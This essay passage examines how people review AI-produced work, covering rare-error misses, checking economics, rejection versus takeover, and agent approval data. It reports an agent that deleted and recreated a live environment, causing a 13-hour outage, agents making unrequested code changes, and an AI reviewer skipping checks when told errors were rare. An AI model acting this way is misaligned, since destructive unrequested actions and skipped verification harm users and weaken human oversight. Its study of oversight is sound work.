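Frequent errors of one kind may also do little to keep a reviewer alert to rare errors of another. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* (Association for Psychological Science) describes a Duke University study of data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden objects in simulated X-rays of luggage. Half of the searches contained something to find, so players had no reason to expect empty bags. Yet they found 30 very rare kinds of object only 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for objects that turned up in more than 1 percent of cases (Medical Xpress, 2013). The data come from more than 20 million searches, but nobody designed the game as an experiment, and some rare objects may be harder to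 recognise. If the pattern carries over, a reviewer who often catches misnamed variables could still miss a rare security hole.

### The prevalence effect

As AI improves, errors of every kind become rarer. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the prevalence effect. This differs from the vigilance decrement. The signal appears only briefly in the classic vigilance experiments, whereas in prevalence experiments people carry out a series of separate searches, and each picture usually stays on the screen until they decide. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws this contrast for breast screening in North America, where three or four women in every thousand have cancer and the images remain until the expert moves on.

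The freedom to take more time therefore does not remove the effect by itself, since the people who show it already have that freedom.

The best-known demonstration is *Rare items often missed in visual searches* by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005). Their subjects searched displays somewhat like those that baggage screeners see. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the displays did. The researchers attributed this to people ending each search a little sooner when they keep answering "nothing there" and keep being right. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reviews research that supports this explanation, in which many of the misses occurred because the searcher gave up before looking at the target. The airport screeners in the previous section also stopped too soon, but they were tired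 from hours of work, whereas rare targets can have this effect in the first hour.

The two effects may still have a common source. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. They concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. Even if they are right, a reviewer who works at their own pace is still at risk of missing rare errors.

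### Letting people correct themselves

Reviewers can usually go back and change an answer, and one experiment suggested that this might be enough to keep people from missing rare targets. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) had 20 young adults look for a tool, such as a hammer or saw, among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Subjects could search as long as they liked, and half could also press a key during the next trial to reverse their previous answer.

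| Share of displays with a tool | Missed, no correction | Missed, with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before corrections, the second group missed 8, 19 and 27 percent, much like the first. Many of these misses were response errors, in which people saw the tool just after pressing "absent". Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no influence on errors when people can correct themselves. That conclusion is too strong, because misses still rose from 4 to 10 percent after corrections, and a study with ten people per group could easily fail to establish a real increase of that size.

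Later experiments, including one with simulated baggage by Van Wert and colleagues (2009), contradicted them. People who could correct themselves missed fewer targets, but they still missed a larger share when targets were rare than when targets were common, according to Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017).

Reviewers mainly go wrong by missing problems, not by pressing the wrong button. Subjects in the 2007 experiment answered in under three seconds on average, and after pressing the same key hundreds of times, they were bound to press it too early now and then. Someone who approves a bad ten-page contract after fifteen minutes has usually overlooked the bad clause or never read it closely. Being able to withdraw the approval doesn't help if they see no reason to.

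Fleck and Mitroff doubted that their result applied to slower work. They noted that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and cited a 2003 study that found no significant prevalence effect among them. More recent research has found the effect in trained radiologists, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and in drivers, who are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

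### What else has helped

Other remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists the ones that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007. Forcing people to answer more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together or adding common targets in the hope that people would then find the rare ones. Only one method worked, which was to interrupt the rare-target trials with short bursts in which targets were frequent and people learned whether each answer was right. They then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

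Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a 2013 study in which Wolfe and another group of colleagues tested the idea on newly trained airport screeners. The screeners examined five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth, where they were common. The screeners were better at finding threats in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over into the fifth. So professional training does not protect people from the effect, but a period with frequent errors to find can improve their detection for a while afterwards. The study can't show how long the improvement lasts, because only one set followed the fourth.

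Whether a second reader helps depends on why the first one missed the error. *Errors in visual search* found that when targets are clearly visible, misses may be almost completely random, so a second look has a good chance of catching them. When targets are hard to see, people more often miss the same ones again.

How many rare errors reviewers miss also depends on how an organisation combines their answers. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the prevalence effect among people who label images, even after pooling several people's labels for each image. Pooling usually reduced errors, but it increased them where individuals missed more than half of the rare targets. For example, if three people each miss 55 percent of targets, independently of one another, a majority vote misses 57 percent. If one objection is enough to stop the item, the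 three together miss only 17 percent. A team that relies on several reviewers to catch rare errors should therefore let any one of them block the work.

### Reviewers who never learn whether they were right

One line of research suggests the opposite. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. Partway through, the share of dots from the blue half of the range dropped from 50 to 10 percent. Subjects who learned after every answer whether they had been right became more reluctant to call a dot blue, while those who got no feedback became more willing and started calling purplish dots blue. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice only that they keep saying "no", suspect they have become too strict, and compensate by saying "blue"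 more readily.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found much the same in a search for a letter T among Ls. With feedback, people missed more targets when the share of displays with a T was 20 percent than when it was 80 percent. Without feedback, rarity had no reliable effect on misses, but false alarms went up. (A target that appears one time in five is not very rare, so this is a mild test.)

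Many reviewers get little feedback on what they approve. These results suggest that better AI might lead them to send back more sound work over trivial flaws. That would be a different problem from the one the readiness argument predicts.

The tool-search experiment doesn't fit this account well. It also gave subjects no feedback, yet misses still tripled. But it told subjects before each set of trials how often tools would appear, so perhaps people search less when they know that targets are rare, however they learned it. Reviewers generally have some idea of how good their AI is, from its reputation or their own experience, so they probably resemble the subjects who knew how often targets would appear. The code reviewers described earlier also approved more of the agents' work as they gained experience.

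### From pictures to code and prose

All this evidence matters more if reading is similar to searching a picture. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) argue in *Normal blindness* that overlooking a typo and overlooking a T among Ls are the same kind of error. On their account, people fully process only some of what is in front of them at any moment, and drop an item if identifying it takes too long. Their explanation is plausible for mistakes visible on the page, such as a missing "not" or a minus sign that should be a plus.

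Wolfe and colleagues describe experiments in which people searched for particular objects, such as one specific shoe, and for whole categories, such as any animal. The searchers missed many more of the category targets, especially when those were rare. Reviewers are worse off than searchers in this respect, because they are looking for anything wrong with a report, which is a broader category than "any animal".

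Many errors do not look like errors. A revenue figure from the wrong quarter can look as plausible as the right one, so a reviewer has to open the company's filing to catch the mistake. When such errors are rare, reviewers may become less likely to check the filing, and studies of where people's eyes land are weak evidence about that decision.

It is also unclear what counts as one search, and the laboratory work can't settle the question. If each line of a 500-line program has a 0.1 percent chance of containing a bug, about 39 percent of such programs contain at least one. Bugs are therefore common if reviewing the whole program is one search, but ten times rarer than the targets in the 2005 experiment if each line is a separate search.

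Direct tests on text are few and small. Sawyer and Hancock gave 33 students a batch of emails in which 1, 5 or 20 percent had malicious attachments, and students were worse at spotting the attachments when they were rarer. Kaspersky, a security company, warns in its summary of the study that the sample is too small and too student-heavy for the results to be accepted blindly. Judging a suspicious email is also much quicker than judging a report. Levari and colleagues had people judge proposals for scientific experiments, a task closer to review. Lyu and colleagues recount that when unethical proposals became rare, people classed more of the borderline ones as unethical, another example of the fussy pattern.

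The nearest evidence for code is about the order in which files are reviewed. In *First Come First Served* (2022), developers reviewed a code change that contained two bugs, and the order of the files varied. They were more likely to find one of the bugs, a mishandled corner case, when its file came first than when it came last. For the other bug, a missing "break" statement, the difference was not significant. The developers said afterwards that they did not think the order had affected them. This suggests that some reviewers put less effort into later files without knowing it, much as searchers quit early. The study doesn't show that reviewers quit earlier when bugs are rare, and no experiment on code review seems to have varied the share of faulty changes and counted the misses. This effect of rarity probably exists in code review, since it turns up widely elsewhere, but the laboratory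 percentages are only a rough guide to its size.

### How many errors get through

Missing a larger share of errors is compatible with letting fewer through. Take 1,000 items and apply the miss rates from the 2005 experiment:

| Share of items wrong | Wrong items | Share missed | Errors caught | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 465 | 35 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 7 | 3 |

The reviewer of the better AI catches only 70 percent of its errors, compared with 93 percent for the other reviewer, but lets through fewer than a tenth as many. Even a reviewer who caught nothing in the better AI's 1,000 items would pass only 10 bad ones. The tool-search figures show the same pattern. Reviewers missed 50 errors per thousand items when half of the items were wrong, 19 when a tenth were, and about 6 when a fiftieth were. The number of missed errors would increase only if the miss rate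 grew by a larger factor than the error rate shrank, and it didn't come close to doing so in either experiment.

For a fixed amount of work, the prevalence effect cancels part of the benefit of better AI. An organisation can lose the rest by accepting more work. In the tool-search figures, reducing the error rate from 10 to 2 percent cuts escapes to about a third, so tripling the number of items would return them to about their original level. In a similar example from Naito, AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

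The table also gives every error the same weight. If an AI stops making small mistakes but keeps making large ones, the number of errors that get past review can fall by 90% while the damage falls only slightly.

### When it pays to check everything

If errors are rare enough, a full check costs more than it saves. Lijo works this out for a brief with nine figures. Looking up one figure takes 3 minutes, so checking them all takes 27. An error that reaches the client costs ten hours, or 600 minutes, to put right. If q is the chance that a draft is wrong, a full check is worth more than no check when

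q × 600 > 27

which means when q is above 4.5 percent. With costs like these, an AI that errs in a quarter of its drafts needs a full check every time, and one that errs in 1 percent does not.

This calculation assumes that the check finds every error. For a reviewer who missed 19 percent of errors, the miss rate of subjects at 10 percent prevalence in the tool search, the break-even error rate would be about 5.6 percent. The time lost when an error escapes affects the threshold much more. If it were 6,000 minutes, the threshold would fall to 0.45 percent.

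Most reviewers can also check a draft partially, and Lijo's second model covers this case. The longer a reviewer looks, the less likely they are to find an error in the next minute. In one example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if the reviewer misses it. The best policy is to spend about 17 minutes on a draft if a quarter of drafts are wrong, and about 5 minutes if one in forty is. The reviewer misses about 3 percent of the errors in the first case and 34 percent in the second, but in both cases sends out 0.85 percent of all drafts with an error.

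By this reasoning, a reviewer who spends less time when errors are rare, and so misses a larger share of them (the prevalence effect), may be using that time sensibly. This assumes that the reviewer knows the true error rate, and it doesn't apply to the laboratory subjects, whom the experimenters had told not to miss anything.

The same policy lets errors through when reviewers believe the AI is better than it is. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, so the result isn't direct evidence about people. An AI model checked draft briefs, 30 percent of which contained a planted error. When the instructions gave the true rate, no errors got through. When they put the rate at 3 percent, the model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. These errors all came from skipped lookups, since the model corrected every wrong figure whose source it looked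 up. Warning it to treat the 3 percent rate as unverified made little difference.

An organisation that wants to stop checking therefore needs to measure the error rate first. It needs about 67 audited drafts in a row with no errors to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 4.5 percent, and Lijo's 140 clean briefs meet that requirement. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.45 percent, it would need nearly 670.

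### Better AI, closer analogy

The argument from plants and cockpits therefore describes reviewers better as AI becomes more reliable. A reviewer stays busy and stays in practice while a quarter of the work is wrong, but when only 1 percent is wrong, the reviewer sees a long run of good results, gets out of practice and lets their attention wander, like the operators Bainbridge described. Bastani and Cachon, whom Naito cites, find that supervisors must be paid more to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate.

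This hardly matters when a missed error wastes little time, because below the break-even rate nobody needs to check the work or be ready to catch errors. The analogy is closest where errors are rare but each one wastes a lot of time. If each missed error wastes 6,000 minutes, an AI that errs in 1 percent of its work is still above the break-even rate, and fully checking every item is worth the time. A reviewer who handles 20 items a day would meet one error a week on average and, at the miss rate from the 2005 experiment, would miss about one in every three or four.

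## Rejecting work instead of taking over the controls

A pilot who notices that the autopilot is misbehaving has to fly the aircraft, whereas a reviewer who notices that a draft contract is wrong can reject it without having to fix it. Much of the readiness argument is about how badly people perform after they notice a failure, so it may not apply to someone whose only duty at that point is to reject the work.

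### Five ways to respond to a failure

Operators can take over a running process or shut it down. Reviewers can reject a piece of work, return it with a diagnosis, or redo it themselves. These acts require different things:

| Act | What the person needs |
|---|---|
| Taking over a running process | Skill at the controls, a current picture of the process, and a diagnosis, all while the process keeps moving |
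| Shutting it down | To notice that something is wrong, and to know how to stop safely |
| Rejecting work | To notice that the work is not good enough, or that they cannot tell whether it is |
| Returning it with a diagnosis | To locate the fault and explain it well enough for someone else to fix it |
| Redoing it | Production skill, and time |

Noticing a fault and correcting it are separate abilities even in a plant. Bainbridge cited research showing that training people to recognise faults does not teach them to handle unknown faults or choose corrective actions. Similarly, a reader can see that a chapter doesn't work, and reject it, without knowing how to repair it or being able to offer a useful diagnosis.

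A reviewer can reject work without finding an error in it. "I can't follow this" is reason enough to refuse a code change. But an operator who can't follow what the plant is doing is already in an emergency.

### How far the cheap-shutdown rule goes

Bainbridge's rule is to use automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. It covers much of this case, since refusing a draft is about as simple and cheap as stopping gets. Refusal removes the botched takeover, one of the two problems that the readiness argument predicts, so a reviewer no longer needs to stay in practice at producing the work in order to respond.

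Rejecting work doesn't solve the other problem, the missed failure. Under Bainbridge's rule, the equipment shuts itself down, so it doesn't matter whether the operator is paying attention. But a reviewer has to notice a bad draft before rejecting it, so the previous section's points about rare errors still apply.

Cheap refusal does make up for some weakness in detection, because a reviewer can act on a mere suspicion. Let p be the chance that a draft is wrong, judging by what the reviewer has seen so far. Let H be the cost of letting a bad draft through, and R the cost of getting and reading a replacement. If the replacement is sound, rejecting is worth it when

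p × H > R

If an escaped error takes up 600 minutes, which is Lijo's figure, and a new draft and a second reading take, say, 30 minutes, the reviewer should reject whenever p is above 5 percent. A refinery operator would not shut down the plant over a 5 percent chance that something was wrong.

### Who supplies the replacement

That threshold depends heavily on R. If the replacement must come from a colleague who needs an eight-hour day to write it, R is 480 minutes and the threshold rises to 80 percent. On these numbers, a reviewer who is fairly sure the draft is wrong would still do better to accept it.

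Whether rejecting work is safe also depends on what happens while there is no replacement. Rejecting a change to a working program usually leaves the existing version running, which is close to a safe shutdown, but rejecting a court filing an hour before the deadline leaves the client with nothing to file. Refusing a security patch leaves the hole open, yet accepting one can also do harm. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reports that IT teams have been rushing to fix flaws that AI had uncovered, and that some of the patches caused system failures. The reviewer of an urgent patch is in something like the pilot's position, since neither accepting nor refusing is safe.

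A reviewer who rejects work doesn't have to produce the replacement if the organisation has another writer, another supplier or an old version to fall back on. A team that has stopped writing its own code may have none of these, and then the obvious choice is to send the rejected work back to the AI that produced it.

### Sending it back to the same AI

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve of them worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, and most were heavy users. The developers said that when they asked an agent to fix one fault, it might also change other parts of the code, some for no good reason. They felt obliged to read everything again after each fix because, as one put it, "you have to review it again."

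Each round gives the reviewer another chance to miss a fault. Suppose a reviewer catches 70 percent of faulty versions, never rejects a sound one, and keeps sending work back until a version passes. If each version has a 25 percent chance of being wrong, regardless of what came before, about 9 percent of the work that finally passes is wrong, compared with 25 percent without review.

Rejecting work works much less well on a task that the AI cannot do, because every version is faulty. The chance that the reviewer has accepted a bad version is 30 percent after the first, 51 percent after the second and 66 percent after the third. A reviewer who keeps rejecting versions and asking for new ones will eventually accept a bad one.

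These figures treat each reading as a fresh attempt, which is too simple. A reviewer who has found a fault knows where to look for it next time, but one who checks only for the old fault may miss a new one. Still, the calculation suggests limiting the number of rounds, a remedy that plant operators don't have. A third failure is good evidence that the AI can't do the task, and the reviewer can then drop the work or give it to a person.

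Diagnosing a problem well can also take more skill than the word "reviewer" suggests. One of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had to redo part of the work to return it properly. The developer said that when an agent's plans keep missing the point, they "bite the bullet" and write the central piece of the code by hand.

### After the work is accepted

A reviewer can reject work only before accepting it, so for accepted work, takeover is only postponed. Accepted code becomes part of a program that people use, which is a running process like any other. If it fails, the engineers on call have to diagnose the failure and keep the service going, which is takeover in Bainbridge's sense. Each acceptance may be reasonable on its own, but after a year the team may depend on a large system that nobody on it wrote or has in working storage.

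*LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) describes an outage of this kind. While reorganising a program, an AI moved some code from one file to another and changed a "break" to a "continue". "Break" ends a loop and "continue" starts its next round, so a step meant to log an error ran endlessly and crashed the system. Anyone who spotted the changed word before the code went live could have rejected it in seconds, but after the crash somebody had to work out the cause.

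Repairs can go wrong in the same way. In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, the incident manager J. Paul Reed describes a company that ran the same service in both Java and Go. The Go version mishandled an unusual case, so the responders asked an AI to translate the relevant Java code into Go. They used AI because they didn't know Go, so they struggled to review the result. It had no unit tests because nobody had asked for any. They deployed it, and it caused a second incident. The clean-up took days, and Reed guesses that the AI's code made the whole affair two to three times longer.

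Reed says he can't prove that estimate. The story comes from a pool that incident specialists share, without the company's name, so outsiders can't check it. The author of the Go service had also left long before, and the team that owned it knew little Go, so the AI didn't cause the missing knowledge. It did let people change code they couldn't read. Reed thinks that if the person coordinating the response had known this, they would have found someone who knew Go. Bainbridge's operators could also call a more experienced colleague.

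The best-known outages of 2026 are weaker examples. According to Fortune (2026), an internal Amazon document about a run of incidents in its shop originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting for which the document was written. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools, when an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news* lists nine large outages from one week in November 2026, with any reported causes, and traces none of them to AI-written code.

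One of those November outages supports a reply to the objection. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, describes a fix that Microsoft released in July with a bug that made servers lock up under a certain kind of load. The bug was in the live system for more than three months before the outage. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the failure. Woodruff believes this, and points out that people had written, reviewed and tested these systems in the old way. Organisations were running software that nobody fully understood long before AI wrote any of it. The objection must therefore be that AI makes this worse, by adding code faster and by leaving fewer people who remember writing it. That may be common sense, but none of these cases measures it.

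Engineers can also often undo a change, which makes shutdown easy again. This works best when the failure comes soon after the change. After three months, other changes may depend on the faulty one, and undoing it may break them.

The better remedy is to review for understanding as well as for errors. Reed argues that reviewing AI-written code matters partly because the reviewer will have a mental model of it if it fails two weeks later. One developer in the Microsoft interviews reads and approves every line because colleagues make decisions that rely on that developer knowing how the code works. Another spent a long time on a change as small as a font size, because an agent had written the code and their understanding of it was "very surface level".

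So a reviewer only has to detect a problem to reject work, but accepting it responsibly can take much more if somebody will have to run it. This doesn't apply to a leaflet or a memo, because nobody will have to take it over, although it may still do harm if it is wrong.

### When the AI acts instead of drafting

Rejection works only if a reviewer can see the AI's work before it takes effect. An agent can run a command, send a message or spend money before there is anything to review. In December 2025, according to a Financial Times report quoted by the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its coding agent Kiro make some changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A cost calculator that customers used was down for 13 hours, and rejecting the deletion afterwards could not have prevented that. Amazon blamed user error, not the AI.

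The usual safeguard is to make the agent ask before each action, which in principle turns live supervision back into a series of small reviews. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that rate alone proves little. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, and at one point replaced the text of a single request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

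The testers were not protecting their own files, and people may be more careful with a database they would have to restore themselves. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change. But the fall within sessions is harder to attribute to either of these, and it is what the premise about poor attention predicts.

When Claude Code shows the same users a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for individual requests. A plan is a piece of work they can read and judge, whereas a request interrupts them in the middle of something else. The figures show that people readily reject AI work when it comes in a form suited to rejection, but not that they detect errors better, since they may turn down a plan because they want something different.

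### How people supervise agents in practice

Many users stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, found that newer users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and that the share passed 40 percent among people with about 750 sessions behind them. Over the same range of experience, interruptions became more common. People with around 10 sessions broke in on about 5 percent of the agent's turns, and experienced users on about 9 percent. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages, and half of them last under about 45 seconds.)

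Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when something needs redirecting. If so, they have moved from reviewing to something like an operator's job. But only some of the interruptions suggest attentive monitoring. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a person can notice without following the work. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks.

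The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents at work. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning unless prompted, and they relied on signs such as an unusually long run to notice problems. The researchers suspect this is because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finish quickly and are easy to check at the end. The developers instead put their effort into restricting what the agent could do and agreeing on a plan with it beforehand, and into reviewing the result afterwards.

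When these developers did step in, they seldom took over the controls. One found that an agent given new directions halfway through "doesn't get back on track", and so stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again. Shutting down and restarting like this takes far less skill than steadying a chemical plant by hand. In Anthropic's data, users took the next step themselves in 7 percent of interruptions, and in another 7 percent they had received enough help to carry on alone. Even these users were choosing to finish a job that would not get worse if they waited.

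Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done, so the shutdown is safe only if its actions are reversible. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, but Anthropic treats that as an upper bound because its AI classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The share was 87 percent for actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent for those on the most complex.

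These figures come mostly from programming, which accounted for nearly half of the sample and almost all of Claude Code's use. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare it before they release it. When an agent negotiates with suppliers, people have fewer chances to check its work before it takes effect.

### Handing the approvals to a machine

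In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most individual users and small teams, by default, to approve each action. An automated check now blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible and allows the rest. In the experiment, the check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the check would have allowed. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe, but points out that the check missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

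Rejecting work instead of taking over is close to what Bainbridge recommended for processes that are cheap to stop, and it leaves people free to review finished work. Adobe and the robotics company Nuro, for example, let agents run by themselves, and their engineers read the completed code changes and can reject them in the usual way.

It also recreates her original problem on a small scale. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who then has to judge an unusual situation after a long stretch without having to step in. Unlike a plant operator, the user has the advantage that the agent waits for an answer. But they may know little about what it has been doing. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

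## Work with no fixed target to compare it with

To reject a bad draft, a reviewer needs some idea of what a good one would look like. A process operator can often get a comparable standard from the instruments. Suppose a tank in a chemical plant has a target value of 80°C and a tolerance band of 78 to 82°C. If the gauge shows 83°C, the operator can tell by comparing the numbers that the tank is too hot, without knowing why the engineers chose 80°C.

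Other processes follow a set course over time. If a batch starts at 20°C and should warm by one degree a minute, it should be at 50°C after half an hour. A reading of 80°C would be 30 degrees too high at that point but correct half an hour later. Bainbridge wrote that people who monitor a process like this need special training or displays to know how it should behave. Still, the engineers knew the correct value for every minute before the batch started.

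### Three reasons for having no target

A new essay, program or analysis usually has no such value, for up to three reasons that people tend to run together. The work may be new, so that the last correct version can't serve as a pattern for this one. Many different versions may be acceptable. And the standard may be only partly written down. Each of these can occur without the others:

| Task | New each time | Many acceptable versions | Standard partly unwritten |
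|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a tank at 80°C | No | No | No |
| Adding up this month's invoices | Yes | No | No |
| Writing a program that sorts a list | No | Yes | No |
| Blending a champagne to taste like last year's | No | No | Yes |
| Summarising a contract | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The process-control analogy mostly holds for new work that has one right answer. A reviewer can add up a set of invoices again and compare the two totals, much as an operator compares a reading with its target. When many versions are acceptable, a draft can differ from what the reviewer would have written without being wrong, so the difference doesn't measure error. When the standard is unwritten, reviewers have to supply it themselves, and two competent reviewers may supply different ones.

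An unwritten standard also makes it hard to tell what has gone wrong. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for a fun and engaging version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Mollick could not always tell whether such problems came from the AI, his own taste or his failure to specify what he wanted. An operator whose tank is 3 degrees above its set point of 80 rarely has to question the set point.

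*Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people evaluate language model output, found that fluent language and citations strongly shape people's evaluations and can mask factual mistakes. Reviewers with no clear standard of their own may judge by fluency and citations instead. The study's claim that error has changed from "a measurable deviation to an interpretative condition" goes too far, because some errors can still be measured. If a contract requires 90 days' notice and a summary of it gives 30, the summary is wrong by 60 days.

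### Reviewing a summary of a contract

Suppose a manager asks an AI for a one-page summary of a 40-page software contract before deciding whether to sign it. The draft correctly states that the contract runs for three years, costs £4,000 a month, includes support in office hours, and limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees. But it doesn't mention that the contract renews for another three years, costing a further £144,000, unless the customer cancels at least 90 days before the end.

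A colleague who reviews the draft has no correct summary to compare it with. Before judging it, the colleague has to reconstruct:

1. What the summary is for. Someone deciding whether to sign needs different terms from someone scheduling the payments.
2. What the contract provides, including any definitions and schedules that change the meaning of a plain sentence elsewhere.
3. What the company's situation is. The renewal clause matters more if the company plans to change software when the three years are up.
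4. What contracts of this kind normally contain. This one might not require the supplier to return the customer's data at the end, and only someone who expects such a clause will notice that it isn't there.
5. Which omissions are acceptable. A one-page summary leaves out nearly everything in 40 pages, so an omission is not an error in itself.

A patient reader can find the omission of the renewal clause by comparing the two documents, because the clause is in the contract. Comparing them won't reveal that the clause about returning data is missing, because it is in neither document and its absence leaves no visible gap, as a gauge missing from a control panel would.

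The items on this list need different remedies. The purpose and the company's situation are part of the reviewer's working storage, so the manager could supply them in a short phone call. Reading the contract takes time. The reviewer also needs long-term knowledge of what such contracts normally contain and which omissions matter, which neither a call nor an extra hour will provide.

Simkute and colleagues report a similar concern in medicine. When AI writes the records, doctors may become less familiar with their patients' histories and then spend extra time analysing the records to compensate.

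### Does variety help the reviewer?

Contracts differ from one another, so a reviewer has more to look at than an operator watching a still dial. Premise 4, about poor attention, may therefore be weaker for reviewers, but the evidence for this is thin. Vigilance experiments with several displays had conflicting results. Bainbridge cites a preliminary 1979 study in which operators with a rich pattern of activities also had a strong feeling of achievement, and complex processes were associated with low stress. These correlations concern how operators felt, and the study as she describes it did not measure what they noticed.

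Variety can't fully explain good attention either, since the English mammogram readers kept finding cancers through as many as 200 similar cases. Variety may even draw attention to the wrong thing, because someone absorbed in the argument of a lively report may be less likely to check its figures.

Reviewers may also keep their knowledge longer than operators do. An operator's feel for a plant is useful only at that plant. A reviewer relies on more general knowledge, such as how contracts work or how large a sample should be, and also uses it in meetings and other reading. Bainbridge argued that recall depends on how often people use what they know, which implies that general knowledge should fade more slowly.

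Research on pilots gives some reason to doubt this. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary of a 2014 study by Casner and others, automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but degraded their thinking skills, such as diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Reviewing depends almost entirely on thinking skills. But the degraded skills also included keeping track of a flight in progress, which is more like working storage than like a lawyer's knowledge of contracts. The comparison with pilots therefore doesn't settle how long such knowledge lasts.

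Varied work also gives reviewers training that is hard to arrange in an industrial plant. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so Bainbridge wanted operators to learn general strategies instead of specific responses. A reviewer who checks a lease on Monday and a software licence on Tuesday practises general strategies every week.

### Learning where the AI goes wrong

Most reviewers can't check everything in a draft, so they rely on their experience of where the AI tends to fail. An operator relies on similar experience with a pump that has been in the plant for years. But the AI may do a different task every hour, and its developer may replace it every few months.

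Under the right conditions, people can learn how reliable an AI is. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people learned through repeated experience to correct for an overconfident or underconfident AI. Its participants had feedback and a confidence signal, but many reviewers have neither.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether an odd pattern of errors makes people less willing to use an AI tool. They showed 577 US adults a tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five had failed. Some participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams and others on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on further diagrams, with a 50-cent prize for each success.

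Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid about a cent less than those who had seen them on hard ones, but the difference was not significant. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI with strange weaknesses if they can see clearly where those weaknesses are. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but it is easy to predict. The failures in the experiment followed a simple pattern that participants could see in ten examples, while errors in contract summaries probably don't follow such a pattern.

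The bids also changed less than the failure rates. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the rate shown, and who cared only about average winnings, should have bid up to 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five. That is a difference of 20 cents, but the actual bids differed by 6. But participants had to write the prompts themselves, so their bids also depended on how well they expected to do that.

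Experience from one task can mislead people about the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI, whose accuracy differed by task, for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Participants whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, they revised their estimates in the right direction, but at about half the rate given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

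Suppose a reviewer believes that an AI is right 80 percent of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it succeed in 8 of 10 cases. The AI then gets only 5 of the next 10 right. By Bayes' rule, the estimate should fall to 13 out of 20, or 65 percent. A reviewer who lowers the estimate by only half as much will still put it at about 73 percent, and will carry some of that excess trust into the next task.

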